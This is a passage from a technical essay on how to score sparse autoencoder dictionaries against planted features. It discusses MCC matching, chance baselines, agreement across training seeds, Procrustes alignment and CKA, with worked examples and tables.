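They also repeated the experiments with features that differed in how often and how strongly they fired, following a Zipf distribution, in which a few features dominate and most are rare. With either the codes or the directions given, the code scores rose: from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the MLPs in the first set-up, and from about 0.75 to 0.85 at best in the second. When both had to be learned, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. (The paper doesn't say whether this last range refers to codes or directions.)

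The code scores may be a poor measure of the share of features recovered, because about half of the planted strengths are negative and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't reproduce them. With three of 16 features active, a latent that copies every positive strength exactly and is zero otherwise has a correlation of only about 0.73 with the planted strengths. The paper's proof has a weaker requirement, counting a code as correct if it gives the absolute value of each strength. But a latent that did this perfectly would have zero correlation with the signed strengths, and taking the absolute value of the correlation would still give zero. Some of the gap between the scores and 1 may therefore come from the signs rather than from poor encoders.

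A high code MCC doesn't guarantee a sparse code either, because tiny nonzero values barely affect a correlation. The sparse coding method left many latents at such values instead of zero, so O'Neill and colleagues had to choose a threshold before counting the active ones.

The comparison also depends on how well each method is implemented. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced their basic sparse coding with an established algorithm, least angle regression, both kinds of MCC rose substantially. In the same dimensions, with 50,000 activations, Song and colleagues found that a TopK SAE that kept the correct number of latents reached a direction MCC of 0.97, while a standard SAE reached 0.63. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test TopK SAEs.

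### Dictionaries of different sizes

The matching described so far assumes equal numbers of latents and planted features. When the numbers differ, some latents or features must stay unpaired. The Hungarian algorithm still works if the smaller side is padded with dummy entries of similarity zero. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* pads in a similar way, adding channels of random noise to pair with the surplus latents, and then averages over the real signals only. O'Neill and colleagues switch to greedy pairing when the sizes differ. Greedy pairing can only lower the score, in the worst case to half the optimum, and it makes scores for different numbers of latents harder to compare.

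The choice of divisor matters more. Song and colleagues' formula divides by the size of the smaller dictionary, so unmatched features in the larger one don't affect the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for a benchmark with 16,384 planted features. At that width, an SAE could score a perfect 1.0 with three quarters of the planted features missing. They choose a narrow SAE because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents, but the MCC then measures the quality of the latents and is a poor measure of how many planted features they cover.

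Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a second score, uniqueness, to detect latents that share a feature. They find the planted feature nearest to each latent, count the distinct features, and divide by the number of latents. The next table gives these scores for the imaginary dictionaries from the MMCS comparison, again with ten orthogonal planted features.

| Learned dictionary | MCC, divided by the smaller size | Same total, divided by ten | Uniqueness |
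|---|---|---|---|
| Ten latents, all copies of feature 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seven latents, each a different feature | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Twenty latents, two copies of each feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ten exact latents, plus 90 halfway between two features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Five latents, each halfway between a different pair | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

One-to-one matching prevents double credit. Unlike MMCS, either version of the MCC scores the five halfway latents well below the seven exact ones. But the usual MCC is perfect for a dictionary with missing features, one with duplicates, and one in which 90% of the latents are blends. Dividing by the number of planted features reveals the missing ones. Uniqueness reveals the duplicates, but it can't exceed 0.5 when there are twice as many latents as features, however good the latents are, and it is perfect for five latents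 that don't isolate any feature. Any MCC should therefore be reported with the sizes of both dictionaries.

### Features with several partial matches

An SAE may also split one planted feature among several latents, but a one-to-one matching counts only one of them. O'Neill and colleagues use signed feature strengths, which would make such splitting quite natural for a ReLU SAE with 32 latents. One latent could fire when a feature is positive and add its direction, and a second could fire when the feature is negative and add the opposite direction, so that together they reproduce the feature exactly. The matching would keep one of the two, with an absolute cosine of 1 and a code correlation of about 0.73, and leave the other unscored.

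Partial matches in direction lower the score more. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that a unit representing one feature has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a unit that mixes $n$ independent features equally, including that one. For three features, this is 0.58. Similarly, if a planted direction lies equally between three perpendicular latents, each latent has a cosine of 0.58 with it, and only one can be its match. They also describe two systems that contain the same features but pair them differently, one as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. With equal weights, matched units have a similarity of only 0.5.

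Partial credit can also make a method look better than it is. A mixture of two independent, equally strong signals has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, so an algorithm that separates nothing can still get a respectable score. *WICA* (2020) describes a similar problem with the ICA version, where the score can stay high when an algorithm has recovered only a small part of the signals.

Longon and colleagues use soft matching, which lets units share partners. Applied to dictionaries, it gives each of the $N$ planted features a weight of $1/N$ and each of the $L$ latents a weight of $1/L$. It then distributes all of the features' weight over the latents, with each latent receiving exactly $1/L$, to maximize the weighted average similarity. When $N = L$, this gives the same score as the best one-to-one matching.

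Soft matching has to use every latent, so surplus latents affect the score. In the table, the seven exact latents would get 0.70, and the dictionary with 90 blends would get 0.74 if the blends were spread evenly over the features. Twenty latents with two copies of each feature would still get 1.0, but uneven numbers of copies lower the score. Suppose there are two orthogonal planted features and three latents, two of them copies of the first feature and one an exact match for the second. Each feature has a weight of 1/2 and each latent a weight of 1/3, so the two copies together have 1/6 more weight than the first feature. That excess has to be matched to the second feature, at a similarity of zero, and the score is 0.83. Soft matching also gives the five halfway latents 0.71, because each can again be matched to two features.

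Longon and colleagues used the method to compare pairs of small networks, trained from different starting weights on the same 64 sparse inputs. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network and removed the latents that never fired, so the two sets of latents could differ in size. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, the latents matched much better than the neurons did, and with 32 the score came close to 1. The score fell with eight neurons, and they suspect this was because the two networks had few features in common.

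Soft matching averages over partial matches but doesn't combine them. In the signed example, both latents have a code correlation of about 0.73 with their feature, so soft matching also gives 0.73, even though subtracting one latent from the other would recover the strength exactly. Fitting each planted strength with a weighted sum of latents would give full credit, but it could also unmix latents that blend several features. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* raises this objection to an older score based on a linear classifier. The classifier can do the unmixing itself, so a high score doesn't show that the method has separated anything.

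## Chance scores and agreement between training runs

On a real network, a researcher can train the same SAE twice and match the two learned dictionaries, much as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge compared dictionaries of different sizes. Song and colleagues recommend doing this routinely with the pairwise MCC, the MCC between the decoder directions of two SAEs that differ only in random seed. If this score could substitute for the MCC against planted features, researchers could measure feature recovery without knowing the true features.

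### Two scores on the same data

Song and colleagues tested the idea in their experiment with 16 planted features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, where TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. They trained both kinds with 16 latents from five seeds, and tracked the pairwise MCC and the MCC against the planted directions during training. For both kinds, the two scores followed the same course and ended at similar values. The conference version of the paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the standard SAEs peaked at 0.72 before getting worse.

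They conclude that the pairwise MCC is a justifiable proxy for the score against the planted features, and in practice a lower bound on it. Part of this follows from geometry. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.97 with the same planted direction, each is about 14 degrees from it, so they are at most about 28 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.88 with each other. Runs that all recover the planted features must therefore agree, unless they have surplus latents. On a real network, however, researchers need to infer the reverse, that runs which agree have recovered the network's features.

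Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. They prove that a TopK SAE's dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the encoder exactly recovers every sparse code from the activation the decoder produces from it. With perfect reconstruction and enough data, two such SAEs must have the same dictionary up to order and scale. But an SAE with more latents than dimensions can't recover every code exactly if two latents may fire together. Each encoder row would have to give 1 for its own decoder direction and 0 for all the others, which is possible for at most as many latents as there are dimensions. The conference version requires only approximate recovery, so the theorem is more a reason to expect agreement than a guarantee of it.

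### What unrelated dictionaries score

To interpret a score of 0.63, we need to know what a dictionary would score without learning anything. Take a fixed direction $u$ and a random direction $w$ in $d$ dimensions. One way to draw $w$ is to take $d$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and divide the list by its length. All directions are equally likely, so we can choose the axes to make $u$ lie along the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $w$, and

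$$\cos^2(u, w) = \frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right).$$

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and have equal averages, so its average squared cosine with any fixed direction is $1/d$. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that the average absolute cosine in 512 dimensions is about 0.035.

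A matching score is higher because it picks the best of many candidates. In high dimension, the probability that a random direction has an absolute cosine above $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $L$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ is about $L$ times this, which drops to one at

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln L}{d}}.$$

The nearest of $L$ random directions therefore has an absolute cosine of at most about this size. For 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, this approximate limit is 0.15, so a score of 0.7 would be far above chance.

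In eight dimensions, a score of 0.7 is close to chance. For 16 directions, the exact distribution puts the average nearest match at 0.68. The approximation gives 0.83 because it is too crude for so few dimensions. One-to-one matching has a slightly lower chance level, about 0.62, because two directions can't share the same match. Rotating one dictionary to fit the other before matching raises the chance level.

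The table compares some of Song and colleagues' scores with approximate chance levels, calculated for random dictionaries of the same sizes. The last two rows come from an experiment with 800 planted features in 20 dimensions and 80 latents.

| Comparison | MCC | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE with 16 planted features, 8 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Standard SAE with the same 16 features | 0.63 | 0.62 |
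| 80 latents with 800 planted features, 20 dimensions | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 80 latents with the 80 latents of another run | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The standard SAE's final score is about what a random dictionary would get. Two random dictionaries match each other about as well as either matches the planted one, so the SAE's similar final pairwise score is unsurprising. The shared rise and fall during training is better evidence that the two scores move together.

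Chance also explains much of the apparent lower bound in the 20-dimensional experiment. The pairwise score was 0.12 below the score against the planted features, but random dictionaries would show a gap of about 0.14. Each latent is compared with 800 planted directions but only 80 directions from the other run, so its best match among the planted directions will usually be closer.

### Errors that every run shares

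Training an SAE twice from the same seed, with everything else fixed, would give a pairwise MCC of 1.0 however bad the SAE was. Changing the seed exposes errors that depend on the starting weights or the order of the data, but not errors caused by the loss, the sparsity setting or the data themselves, because those stay the same in every run.

The pairwise score between training runs can be higher than their score against the planted features, so it isn't a lower bound on that score in general. Suppose two perpendicular planted features always fire together with equal strength. The sparsest solution is a single latent halfway between them, and every successful run will find it. The runs then agree perfectly on this latent, but its cosine with either planted feature is only 0.71.

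Both scores can also be high when the runs miss most of the planted features. If each run recovered the same 80 of 800 planted features exactly, the pairwise MCC and the MCC against the truth would both be 1.0.

In Song and colleagues' own data, agreement sometimes changed without a change in recovery. They divided the 800 planted features into clusters and drew the active features for each input from a single cluster. When they increased the number of clusters from one to 100, the pairwise MCC rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while the MCC against the planted features stayed at about 0.74. Someone looking only at agreement would have wrongly concluded that the SAEs recovered the planted features better when the data had more clusters.

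Agreement between runs can also understate how well the latents recover the planted features. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the MCC against the truth was 0.95 but the pairwise MCC was 0.77. The MCC against the truth is high if each planted feature has one good latent, whatever the other 80 latents do. The pairwise MCC matches all 160 latents with those of another run, including duplicates and leftovers that vary with the seed. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, and it makes a low pairwise score hard to interpret when the number of features is unknown.

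They then tested the effect of a wrong sparsity setting. They planted 40 features in eight dimensions, made eight active on each input, and trained TopK SAEs that kept between two and 16 latents. The MCC against the planted features was highest when the SAE kept eight. It dropped sharply when the SAE kept fewer and more gently when it kept more. An SAE that keeps too few latents has to merge features or leave some out. One that keeps too many can still represent all of them, but has room for near-duplicates.

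Song and colleagues suggest choosing the number of latents the SAE keeps by training at several settings and looking for high agreement between runs, and erring 20–50% too high when in doubt. They also warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that the SAE keeps too few latents and every run has found the same incomplete set of features. The setting with the highest agreement is therefore not necessarily the correct one.

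This experiment is also an odd test of sparsity. Any eight independent directions can reproduce every activation in an eight-dimensional space, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply when eight features are active. Two unrelated dictionaries of 40 directions in that space would also have an MCC of about 0.7, which leaves only a narrow range of scores for distinguishing good settings from bad ones.

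On a real language model, Pythia-160M, the pairwise scores were well above chance. For 768-dimensional activations and SAEs with 16,384 latents, the formula gives a chance level of at most about 0.16. Song and colleagues picked the settings with the highest agreement for each design, which gave scores of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for standard SAEs. They also had a language model describe the latents in matched pairs and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28 out of 10, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.71. This is good evidence that closely matched latents respond to similar text, but two runs could equally well learn the same mixture of features and get the same description for it. Song and colleagues caution in the conference version that high consistency does not guarantee faithful explanations or a complete set of features.

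### Agreement measured against chance

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score that random dictionaries get on the same metric. Each metric needs its own baseline because nearest-match and one-to-one scores have different chance levels. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent, because different pairs can share a run. For example, five runs give ten pairs, and one bad run affects four of them.

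In its most striking result, SAEs trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations could appear to have converged in reconstruction while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds was still within 1.5% of chance. If chance were 0.150, for instance, the measured similarity would be no higher than about 0.152. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in the latents' activity and effects lagged behind. The study therefore also compares when latents fire and what happens after interventions, and includes synthetic data with known features as a control. Only the synthetic control can directly show that a direction is wrong when all runs have learned it.

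In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the MMCS between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. Liu's formula for the chance level, derived from the largest of many random cosines, agreed with simulations to within 0.03% in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

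Such multiples are hard to compare across models. Perfect agreement is 3.3 times chance when the chance level is 0.30, as in Liu's small transformer, but 6.7 times chance when it is 0.15. Liu's Pythia-410M SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but this doesn't mean that their dictionaries agreed more closely than those that reached 2.44 times chance. Reporting the raw score together with the chance level avoids this problem.

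A score far above chance may have little to do with learned features. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing, the MMCS between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of ordinary training. This is probably because such restarts often point dead latents toward individual activations, and runs on the same data draw on the same activations. Similarly, Peigné's dictionaries of raw activations had an MMCS of about 0.65 with the planted features before any training. A random dictionary is too weak a baseline to reveal this effect, so a dictionary of randomly chosen activations would be better.

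In larger models, much of the dictionary still varies between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that some of this variation may come from runs choosing different directions within a shared subspace.

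More data can raise agreement long after reconstruction has levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed a strict match with the reference rose from 2% at five million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at five million. They also point out that two latents can be paired by both the encoder and the decoder matching and still have only a moderate cosine similarity.

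Agreement between directions also doesn't guarantee that the codes agree. Choi and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs from three seeds on the image model CLIP and paired their decoder directions. The paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, and the correlation between the paired latents' values was 0.42.

Researchers can change the training method to raise agreement between runs. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The average nearest-match cosine of the live latents between seeds rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The formula for 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions gives about 0.19. But the penalty killed most of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE of about that size would learn similar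 features, but they did not train one for comparison.

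## Alignment up to rotation and reflection

The scores so far compare directions in a single activation space. Two networks trained separately don't share one, even if they have learned the same features in the same arrangement. To compare them, researchers first rotate one set of directions onto the other, usually by orthogonal Procrustes alignment. This is appropriate when the rotation makes no difference to the network, but otherwise it makes wrong directions score as correct.

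### Where rotation makes no difference

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the output depends on $W$ only through $W^{T}W$:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T} W x + b).$$

An orthogonal matrix $Q$, one with $Q^{T}Q = I$, represents a rotation or a reflection. If it acts on the hidden space, $W$ becomes $QW$, and

$$(QW)^{T}(QW) = W^{T} Q^{T} Q W = W^{T} W.$$

Rotating or reflecting all the learned features together leaves every output the same, so the loss is equal for all orientations. The random starting weights determine which orientation the network learns.

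Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) use this symmetry in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. For very sparse inputs, they write the loss in terms of the lengths of the columns of $W$, the dot products between columns, and the biases. With two hidden dimensions, each solution then belongs to a continuous family of rotated copies. To treat these copies as one solution, they describe a network by the lengths of its columns and the angles between neighbouring columns.

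The symmetry depends on the architecture. If the output stage had its own weights, they could undo any invertible matrix, so alignment would have to allow more than rotations and reflections. Longon and colleagues use a toy model that applies the ReLU to the hidden units instead of the outputs. A rotation there changes which hidden values are negative, and so changes the output. In general, only reordering the units leaves the output unchanged. They compared two such networks on the features both represented and found that almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Rotating one network onto the other could hide that difference.

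Planted positions outside interpretability can have the same symmetry. In *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks*, Cerioli and Cerioli (2026) generate networks whose nodes have hidden coordinates, then try to recover the coordinates from the connections. The connections depend only on the distances between nodes, so no method could recover the orientation. Cerioli and Cerioli therefore align the recovered coordinates with the planted ones before comparing them.

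An SAE trained on one toy network shares that network's activation space, so there is no unknown rotation to remove.

### Finding the best rotation

Suppose we have $N$ learned vectors and $N$ planted vectors in $d$ dimensions, and know which belongs with which. Let the learned vectors be the rows of a matrix $X$ and their planted partners the rows of $Y$. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises the total squared distance

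$$\lVert Y - XQ \rVert^2 = \lVert Y \rVert^2 + \lVert XQ \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{T} X^{T} Y).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so $\lVert XQ \rVert = \lVert X \rVert$ and only the last term depends on $Q$. The task is to make that trace as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes any square matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. For $X^{T}Y$ this gives $U \Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has the stretch factors $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$ on its diagonal. Substituting it in, and moving a factor from one end of the trace to the other, we get

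$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^{T} U \Sigma V^{T}) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Z) = \sum_{i} \sigma_i Z_{ii}, \qquad Z = V^{T} Q^{T} U.$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every $Z_{ii}$ equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity. Solving $V^{T} Q^{T} U = I$ gives

$$Q = U V^{T}.$$

If all the vectors have length one, the trace is the sum of the cosines between partners. The mean cosine after alignment is therefore $(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d)/N$, which one can compute without rotating the vectors.

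Suppose a network has learned the three planted directions, which are 120 degrees apart in a plane, but turned by 90 degrees. Each learned direction is perpendicular to the planted direction it corresponds to, so the mean cosine is 0. Both singular values of $X^{T}Y$ are 1.5, so their sum divided by three is 1, which means that some rotation makes the two sets coincide.

### The pairs have to come first

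The derivation assumes that the pairs are known. In *Towards Optimal Transport with Global Invariances*, Alvarez-Melis, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2019) credit the solution to Peter Schönemann's 1966 work and stress that this assumption makes Procrustes a supervised method. For two toy networks trained on the same inputs, the pairs are known because column $i$ belongs to input $i$ in both, but latents have no such labels.

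Matching by cosine before the rotation can produce the wrong pairs. If the three directions have turned by 70 degrees, each one is 70 degrees from its true partner but only 50 degrees from the next feature. The Hungarian algorithm then shifts every label by one place. Procrustes alignment turns the set by the remaining 50 degrees and gives a cosine of 1.0, even though all three labels are wrong.

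Alvarez-Melis and colleagues search for the pairs and the transformation together. Either one is fairly easy to find when the other is fixed, so one can alternate between them. But the joint problem may have several local optima, so the result can depend on where the search starts. They therefore solve a smoothed version of the problem first and gradually remove the smoothing.

Even a perfect joint search can discard important information because it ignores which feature is which. It is safer to match latents to planted features by the correlation between a latent's values and a feature's strengths. This correlation doesn't depend on the orientation of the activation space, so one can do the matching first and rotate the directions afterwards.

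### Excluding reflections

The solution $UV^{T}$ may be a reflection. Its determinant shows which it is: 1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. To allow rotations only, we replace the formula with

$$Q = U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(1, \dots, 1, \det(UV^{T})\big)\,V^{T}.$$

When $UV^{T}$ is already a rotation, this changes nothing. Otherwise it reverses the direction with the smallest singular value, because that reduces the total of the cosines the least, by $2\sigma_d$.

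The correction matters when an experimenter plants features in a fixed order around a circle. Suppose five features form a regular pentagon, numbered anticlockwise, and a later step moves from each feature to the next by turning the activation 72 degrees anticlockwise. In a mirrored copy, the same turn would lead to the previous feature. The table shows the highest mean cosine for three learned pentagons under increasingly permissive comparisons.

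| Learned order, anticlockwise | Rotation only | Rotation or reflection | Free choice of pairs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the last row the features have different neighbours from the planted ones, and no rotation or reflection raises the mean cosine above zero. A free choice of pairs hides this completely. (Chen, Lau and colleagues can relabel the columns in anticlockwise order without losing anything, because all the inputs in their model are equally common and equally important.)

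In the toy model, reflections are as harmless as rotations, so there would be no reason to exclude them. Excluding them also makes no difference when the vectors leave a dimension unused, because a rotation through that dimension can have the same effect as a reflection. For example, turning a circle over in three-dimensional space changes its direction from anticlockwise to clockwise. In the formula, the unused dimension has a singular value of zero, so reversing it does not change the fit.

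With fewer pairs than dimensions, there is always an unused dimension that a rotation can flip to reproduce any reflection of the vectors. Even when the vectors fill the space evenly, excluding reflections lowers the mean cosine of a perfect mirror image by only about $2/d$, or 0.003 in 768 dimensions. Testing the order around a circle in a large space therefore requires projecting both sets onto the same plane, with the same axes, before fitting the rotation.

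### Mixtures that score 1.0

Suppose two planted features are perpendicular, and an SAE learns two perpendicular directions in the same plane, rotated 45 degrees from the features. Each learned direction mixes the two features equally and has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with both. Alignment undoes the rotation and raises the mean cosine to 1.0.

The score of 0.71 before alignment is the informative one, because this dictionary's codes don't match the planted features. If feature 1 is active alone with strength 2, the learned directions need strengths of 1.41 and −1.41 to reproduce it. One active feature therefore requires two active latents, and a ReLU encoder can't produce the negative value.

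The same thing happens with any number of perpendicular features. One rotation can turn any perpendicular set of unit vectors into any other of the same size, so the score after alignment is always 1.0. If a method returned 768 perpendicular directions with no relation to 768 perpendicular planted features, their nearest-match cosines would be about 0.13 at most, but the score after alignment would still be 1.0.

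Some methods return an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses a linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns and whose encoder is $W^{T}$. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, changes the latents but not the reconstruction, so training can find the right subspace without finding any of the features in it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about principal component analysis.

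This $Q$ multiplies $W$ from the right and mixes the features with each other. In the toy model, $Q$ multiplied from the left, which rotated or reflected the whole space and kept the features separate. When the features are perpendicular, both operations can produce the same set of directions, so we can't distinguish them by alignment. They differ in their effect on the codes, which stay the same in the toy model but lose their sparsity here.

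One safeguard is to report the fitted $Q$ as well as the score. When both dictionaries are in the same activation space, $Q$ should be close to the identity, so a 45-degree rotation is an error in the learned features. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, also inspect $Q$ when they align the coordinates of two language models. A single large entry in each row means the coordinates correspond nearly one to one, while many sizeable entries per row mean each coordinate in one model is a mixture of many in the other.

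### What unrelated directions score after alignment

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so alignment also raises the measured similarity between unrelated sets of them. If $N$ random planted directions are paired with $N$ unrelated random ones, their mean signed cosine is about zero before alignment. After alignment, it depends on how $N$ compares with the dimension $d$.

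When $N$ is far below $d$, the only obstacle to a perfect fit is that the directions within each set overlap slightly, with cosines of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Working out the effect of these overlaps to second order gives a mean cosine of about

$$1 - \frac{N}{4d}.$$

When $N$ is far above $d$, the matrix $X^{T}Y$ is a sum of many unrelated terms. Its $d \times d$ entries behave like independent normal numbers with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/d$. The singular values of such a matrix average $8/(3\pi) \approx 0.85$ times $\sqrt{d}$ times that standard deviation. Adding up all $d$ of them and dividing by $N$ gives

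$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

| Unrelated pairs in 768 dimensions | Mean cosine before alignment | Mean cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 768 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 0.18 |

Alignment can produce a mean cosine of 0.98 between 50 learned features and 50 unrelated planted features in 768 dimensions, so that score would not show that the features match. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable angles, while matching 50 pairs of unit vectors imposes at most 38,350 conditions. Alignment can inflate the score much less in a benchmark like that of Cerioli and Cerioli, which has hundreds of points in a few dimensions. A thousand unrelated pairs in three dimensions would reach a mean cosine of only about 0.05.

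These values hold for pairs fixed in advance. Choosing the pairs by similarity and then rotating raises the chance level further, because both steps increase the same score. A random baseline therefore needs both the matching and the rotation.

### Testing the rotation on other pairs

Fitting $Q$ on some pairs and scoring it on others removes this advantage. For unrelated directions, the cosine on held-out pairs averages zero, because $Q$ contains no information about those pairs.

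But the fitted pairs have to span the space. Suppose the learned dictionary is an exact rotation of the planted one, and we fit $Q$ on 40 pairs in 768 dimensions. The fit determines $Q$ only within the 40 dimensions those pairs span, which contain about 5% of the squared length of another random direction. The held-out cosine would be about 0.05, even though the recovery is perfect. Determining $Q$ completely takes at least 768 independent pairs, because with 767 the fit leaves one dimension undetermined and $Q$ could be either a rotation or a reflection.

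When there are too few features to fit $Q$ on, one can feed the same inputs to both toy networks, fit $Q$ on thousands of pairs of hidden vectors, and then apply it to the feature directions. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare real vision and language models in a similar way. They fit each rotation on 10,000 matched items in at most 500 dimensions and score it on 10,000 others.

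Holding pairs out also helps with single bad features, which an average can hide. For example, among 1,000 pairs in 100 dimensions, 999 learned directions might be exact and one perpendicular to its planted partner. The squared residual of a pair of unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos$, so the bad pair contributes 2 to a total squared length of 1,000. The overall residual is then 0.2% and the mean cosine is 0.999. Listing each feature's residual would reveal the bad one, because the other 999 pairs keep it from shifting the fitted rotation much.

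With few pairs per dimension, listing each pair's cosine after alignment may not show which features the SAE missed. Suppose an SAE learns feature 1 exactly but learns a second copy of it in place of feature 2. Without alignment, the cosines are 1 and 0, which describes the result accurately. The best rotation turns the learned direction halfway towards feature 2, and both cosines become 0.71, so one correct feature and one missing feature look like two mediocre ones. Fitting the rotation on other pairs prevents this, because the feature being tested can't influence the fit.

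### Comparing without a rotation

The Gram matrix $XX^{T}$ contains the dot products between all the vectors in a set. Rotations and reflections don't change it, since $(XQ)(XQ)^{T} = XX^{T}$ for any orthogonal $Q$. Conversely, two sets with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. Comparing Gram matrices therefore ignores the same differences as Procrustes alignment, without fitting $Q$. The vectors must still be in the same order, so learned features must again be paired with planted ones first.

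For the toy model, the Gram matrix of the features is $W^{T}W$. Elhage and colleagues plot this matrix to show which inputs share dimensions. Two networks with the same Gram matrix and the same biases compute the same function.

Gram matrices can also make a difference in geometry easier to see. In their model with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, Chen, Lau and colleagues find one solution in which all six columns form a hexagon and another in which five form a pentagon and the sixth is zero. If we pair the pentagon with five consecutive corners of the hexagon, the mean cosine after alignment is a high 0.96. But the Gram matrices clearly differ, with a cosine between neighbours of 0.31 in the pentagon and 0.50 in the hexagon. The loss also differs, at 0.069 for the pentagon and 0.048 for the hexagon.

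Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular summary of this comparison, and Chan and colleagues use it alongside Procrustes. It subtracts the average vector from each set, multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and scales the total so that identical geometry scores 1. The score does not depend on overall size or orientation.

CKA can also be high by chance. Every unit vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonals of the two dot-product matrices agree whatever the vectors are. For unrelated random directions, CKA is about $1/(1 + N/d)$, which is 0.94 for 50 directions in 768 dimensions and 0.04 for 16,384 directions. Correlating only the off-diagonal entries brings the chance level to zero for any $N$ and $d$, with a typical deviation of about 0.03 for 50 directions.

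No version of the comparison can detect the 45-degree mixture, because two perpendicular features and two perpendicular mixtures of them have the same Gram matrix, the identity.

### More flexible fits

If rotation can inflate the measured similarity between two sets of features, a more flexible transformation can inflate it more. Shang and colleagues measured this effect in a synthetic test. They planted a known correlation between paired points rather than planting feature directions, so their experiment tests the alignment method, not SAEs. The points had 64 dimensions, and the planted correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

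They fitted each type of alignment on 50,000 points and scored it on 20,000 pairs drawn from 10,000 other points. For each pair, they computed the displacement from one point to the other on both sides and measured the cosine between the two displacements. A good method should return the planted correlation. The table gives their results, averaged over ten seeds.

| Alignment | Score when 0.1 was planted | Score when 0.9 was planted | Mean error over all nine levels |
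|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 0.093 | 0.899 | −0.004 |
| The same, with one overall scale | 0.093 | 0.899 | −0.004 |
| The same, with a scale for each dimension | 0.131 | 0.904 | +0.038 |
| Any linear map | 0.151 | 0.907 | +0.063 |

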